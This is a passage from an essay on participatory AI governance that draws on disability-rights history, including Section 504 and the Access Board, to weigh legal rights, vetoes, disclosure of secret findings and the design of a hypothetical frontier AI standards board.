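Disabled people's knowledge is relevant to rules about discrimination and accessibility. *Disability data futures* (Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of thirty national surveys run by the US government, none of which had procedures to make taking part accessible. A developer who tests a model for bias on data like these will miss many disabled people, and disabled people are well placed to notice who is missing. For the same reason, Gillian Mason, one of the paper's four co-authors, wants disabled people to design and govern AI systems, not only to be consulted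 as users.

### Legal rights

Section 504 gave Jim Cherry grounds to sue, even though nobody had asked for it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) offers a useful test for AI rules, which is whether a rule gives an agency a duty or an affected person a right. Its example is the local approval of an AI data center. Zoning rules, utility agreements and perhaps an advisory council guide the decision, but the neighbors may still have no way to see how the center affects their water and electricity costs, challenge it, or get it corrected. By this test, California's frontier AI law mostly creates duties to the state, since only the Attorney General can seek penalties.

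Companies can consult people without being legally required to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, compare this to living under a benevolent dictator, who may treat people well but doesn't guarantee that this will continue. A developer can stop inviting public comment or choose which suggestions count. The EU's AI Act leaves this discretion in place because it only suggests involving outsiders. Bondre adds that participants can seldom conclude "don't build this", since most projects are funded and scheduled on the assumption that they will go ahead.

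Maas and Moreno Inglés want the law to make participation enforceable. An independent party would have to take part in the design process, suggest whom to include and check that developers considered the input. Developers would have to disclose how they used it, and participants could contest the result. The law would not list the stakeholders, because the right people differ even between hospitals. Leaving the list open makes sense for a diagnostic tool, but it would be riskier for a national standard, because vague criteria let an official choose convenient people, as Kennedy did with the autism committee.

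Mushkani and colleagues propose a "Right to AI", a collective right to help set an AI system's goals, data practices and risk thresholds. This goes beyond an individual's right to an explanation or a correction. They adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers, with control held first by companies that treat people as consumers, then by companies that take some feedback, then by governments, and finally by citizens. *The urban right to AI* (2026) calls for rights to audit a system and for "pause triggers", conditions that stop its use. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes giving affected groups authority over deployment thresholds, through paid community bodies and rules written into contracts or regulation.

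AI design practice falls far short of the self-advocacy model. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), based on a review of 80 research papers and interviews with 12 of their authors, found that most projects consulted people on details and left the key decisions to the designers. Some used algorithms or other people as proxies for those affected, although disabled people had spent decades getting rid of human proxies.

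Authors have the strongest legal position of the groups in the table, because copyright existed before AI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, but most individual writers can't afford a lawsuit like that. Suresh and colleagues suggest that writers and publishers combine their claims, perhaps through the NewsGuild, a union for media workers. They could then demand that developers pay for their work or remove it. This is one of the few ways people outside a company could change the foundation model itself. Writers and publishers would get payment and control over their work, but not a say in safety testing.

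### The power to disrupt

The occupiers of 1977 wanted a signature from one official, Joseph Califano. A handful of companies make frontier models, so protesters can at least identify who could agree to their demands. But occupying a company's lobby doesn't stop a model running in a data center hundreds of miles away. Unlike Califano, a company that agrees to slow down may also lose customers to a competitor.

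Workers and authors can withhold something that companies need. So can contractors who rate a model's answers, though a developer may be able to move the work to another country or have a model do some of it. Neighbors of a proposed data center can pressure the officials who decide on zoning. They are a bit like the New Yorkers who, with Jane Jacobs, fought a plan to run a highway through their neighborhood. Mushkani and colleagues cite that case to show that local protest can change official plans. But a data center is easier to move than a highway, so if one town refuses it, the company may just build it in another.

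Companies might share power without a threat if doing so saved them money. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) argues that democratic processes bring legitimacy and cost companies substantially less than reacting to regulation later. But the saving depends on how likely regulation is, and a company that expects neither regulation nor protest saves money by doing nothing. Arnstein found that nearly all the cities that shared power did so because angry residents forced them to.

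### Time, and the objection that participation takes too long

Disabled people had time to argue for a few years about the width of doorways, because a doorway built to the 1991 guidelines may still be there in 2041. But a frontier model may be out of date before an agency has read the comments on it.

The Access Board's record only partly supports the idea that participation itself causes the delay. The sidewalk committee finished in 15 months, and the guidelines then spent more than 22 years with the Board and its overseers. When Congress set a nine-month deadline in 1990, the Board missed it by only about three months. But 15 months is too long for a rule about a particular model's abilities. A standing board that meets every month would be faster than a new committee for each rule. It could also spend longer on lasting rules, such as who can stop a release, and update technical thresholds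 more often.

AI may help with the volume. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says AI tools can now support structured discussion among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens, and that the remaining limits are political and bureaucratic, such as staff, procurement rules and the capacity to audit the tools. But AI summaries didn't give the autism committee more time before its vote. Choksi and colleagues caution that such tools should support a community's own discussions, not replace them.

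### Risks that fall on everyone

An AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon endangers the whole public, including people who have never used it. Unlike disabled people, the public is not a minority with its own organizations, and an organization that volunteers to represent humanity has no members to answer to.

The public can still contribute to decisions about how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that most companies do not directly state how likely or severe a harm they would tolerate. They name an ability that would make a model dangerous and take extra precautions once a model has it. Many also judge "marginal risk", the danger a model adds compared with some baseline, but they use different baselines. A new model can look safe when the baseline is a rival's model that is already dangerous. Experts can estimate the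 added danger, but choosing a fair baseline and deciding how much danger is too much aren't technical questions.

Some researchers have proposed consulting the public or setting up panels with members from different groups, but there is little sign of companies doing this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero on this point after finding "no evidence of asking the public what risk levels they find acceptable".

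Random selection fits this problem better than seats for organizations. Ireland chose 99 citizens at random, to resemble Irish society, for an assembly that considered abortion. About 66 percent of voters later approved its recommendations, according to Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*. Lobbyists cannot easily pack an assembly chosen by lot. But most people already had views on abortion, whereas an assembly on biological weapons would depend heavily on the experts who briefed it. An assembly in one country would also leave out most of the people at risk.

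Even a shared danger doesn't affect everyone equally. A cyberattack that cut off electricity would endanger someone on a home ventilator within hours. Disabled people's organizations could fairly ask for a say in how a standard measures such harm, in addition to their members' votes as citizens.

### The objection from expertise

Critics of citizen bodies say that members lack the knowledge to govern a technical field, and on some questions this is clearly right. For example, people chosen because AI affects them can't normally judge whether a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge is any good, and a confident amateur could do harm.

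Mushkani and colleagues accept this for fields such as medicine and aviation, and propose a hybrid in which communities set the values and goals while specialists set the technical parameters. But setting technical parameters often involves value judgments. For example, whoever chooses the baseline for marginal risk partly decides how much risk the public will bear. Developers' own staff also bring interests as well as knowledge. Affected people therefore need their own experts, whom they can hire and fire, as Philadelphia's residents had in the 1960s. Having lawyers and engineers on the Access Board's committees didn't stop disabled members from contributing.

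### Secret findings

A recent case shows why a company might refuse to tell outsiders what its models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exact timelines. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

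The secrecy is easy to defend, because a published attack could help criminals before everyone has switched. Companies also don't hide every such result. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two earlier attacks in detail and noted that neither affected any system in use. But secrecy also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Nearly everyone who uses the internet depends on cryptography, yet the joint statement doesn't mention the companies consulting anyone outside the US government about disclosure.

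Affected people could help write the disclosure rules without seeing the findings. A standard could specify in advance whom a company must tell, how soon, and when it must publish the rest. Someone whose hearing aid or insulin pump relies on software that is hard to update can give useful advice on a deadline for switching without knowing what the flaw is.

For decisions about a particular finding, a few members could get security clearance. But they couldn't then tell the organizations that sent them what they had learned, so those organizations couldn't judge how well they were represented. Publishing the record after a fixed period would only partly solve this, because the decision would be long past. The need for secrecy is a good reason to limit who sees a dangerous result, but not to deny affected people a say in the rules for handling one.

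### Deadlock

A veto can block a bad rule or prevent any rule from being adopted, and its effect depends on what happens if nobody agrees. If developers may release a model until a standard forbids it, a group that blocks a weak standard leaves the public with none, and developers would be happy to wait. If developers need approval before each release, the same veto stops the release, so they have to negotiate.

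A law could soften this by keeping the last standard in force until the board agrees on a new one, or by giving officials an interim standard to apply. It could also replace the veto with a power to suspend a decision for, say, 60 days while the board reconsiders, similar to the pause triggers in *The urban right to AI*. A suspension is weaker than a veto, but a government is more likely to grant it, and a company gains less from waiting it out.

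### The claim that legislatures already represent everyone

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) objects that wider public participation in AI decisions duplicates existing institutions, uses a lot of resources and creates injustices of its own. Himmelreich argues that AI creates no new form of coercion, because a court or benefits office that uses a model already had power over people, and voters already have ways to control it. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies that carry out collective decisions.

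Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI is now so widely used in medicine, finance and the courts that nobody can opt out of it, and that this is a form of coercion. They agree that participation takes a lot of resources and that not everyone should take part in everything, so they favor having representatives of the affected groups participate.

The objection is strongest for catastrophic risks. Everyone is exposed to them and everyone has a vote, so elected politicians have a better claim than any board to decide for everyone. The objection is weaker for minorities. Congress passed Section 504 almost without noticing it and left the details to an agency, where officials delayed the rules for years and considered weakening them. An elected legislature can choose the goals, but disabled people found that many important decisions came later, when their votes counted for little. People in other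 countries have no vote in the legislatures that regulate the main developers. And a company often decides alone whether to release a frontier model, so there may be no public agency to make more democratic.

Himmelreich's own remedy is compatible with much of what disabled people won. An agency is more democratic when it has to answer comments and a court enforces that duty, and this doesn't require millions of people to attend meetings.

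### A hypothetical standards board

Under the U.S. Code (2017), the president appoints 13 of the Access Board's 25 members from the general public, and at least a majority of those 13 must be disabled. Federal departments and agencies hold the other 12 seats. If Congress created a board of the same size to write binding frontier AI standards and used this formula with "affected by frontier AI" in place of "disabled", affected people would be guaranteed seven seats, or 28 percent.

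Under a simple majority of all 25 members, a standard needs 13 votes to pass. Under a two-thirds rule it needs 17, so nine votes can block it.

| Affected members | Share of the board | Simple majority (13 votes) | Two-thirds rule (17 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28% | The other 18 can outvote them | The other 18 can outvote them |
| 9 | 36% | The other 16 can outvote them | They can block, but not pass, a standard |
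| 13 | 52% | They can pass a standard alone | They can block, but not pass, a standard |

Under the two-thirds rule, seven members who vote together can neither pass a standard nor block one. The 12 federal members, most of whom answer to the same president, can block any standard.

The formula gives affected members one unusual power: they can block a vote by walking out together. At least half of the members needed for a quorum must be public members. If a quorum is 13, seven public members must be present, so if all seven affected members leave, the six who remain are too few for the board to vote. But the board could still have a quorum if one of the seven stayed, and a walkout doesn't get a standard written. The board might also get around a walkout by voting between meetings, which the Access Board can do by email under the bylaw changes in the Federal Register.

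Reserving nine of the public seats for affected people would let them block decisions under the two-thirds rule, so developers and officials would have to bargain with them. Seats without that power may change little. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) studied a German law that gave workers a third of the seats on company boards. Germany dropped the requirement for stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. They compared the two groups and found no effect on wages. Company boards differ from public regulators, and workers care about more than wages, but the result is a reason not to expect much from a minority that others can outvote.

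A developer can capture a block of nine fairly easily, because it needs to win over only one member. It might offer authors a generous licensing deal, and their representative might then see less reason to join disabled users in holding out for discrimination testing. The disability coalition of 1990 faced the same temptation when opponents tried to split off people with AIDS, and it mostly resisted. But its members had worked together for years, unlike authors, parents and data laborers.

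If the president could appoint only people the groups had nominated, members would have a reason to answer to the groups. The Access Board's law doesn't require this, but it staggers the appointed members' four-year terms so that at least three end each year. Staggered terms would have slowed the kind of wholesale replacement that Kennedy made.

The weak point would then be the list of organizations allowed to nominate members. A company could fund a friendly users' association, or an official could recognize one large coalition and ignore its rivals. Applying the membership test in General Comment 7 and requiring nominating groups to disclose their funders would help. Data laborers might have no organization that could pass the test, so someone would first have to pay for them to build one. For risks that everyone shares, the board could fill a few seats by lot. This would prevent anyone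 from nominating a friend to those seats, but the staff who briefed the members chosen this way would have a lot of influence over them.

**A duty to give reasons** would help affected members even when they lost a vote. The board would have to answer their main objections in writing, and reporters, legislators and judges could see when an answer was weak. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a way to make the duty more precise, a "Participation Ledger" that records what people contributed and what influence it had on the system. A board could evade the duty by giving the same vague answer to every objection or by calling its real reasons secret. A company could flood the board with comments that take months to answer. The law would need to let the board group similar comments, and let a cleared judge read any reasons the board withheld.

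**A right to sue.** Groups could go to court if the board skipped the consultation, ignored a serious objection or missed a deadline. As in Cherry's case, a judge could order the board to act but would usually let it decide what the standard says. Federal courts also require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. A blind worker who can't use a system her employer requires could probably show one, but someone who fears a catastrophe that hasn't happened would find it much harder. Developers could sue too, and with far more money for lawyers, they could delay a strict standard for years. Congress could limit such delays by keeping a new standard in force while a court reviews it, unless the judge finds a strong reason to suspend it.
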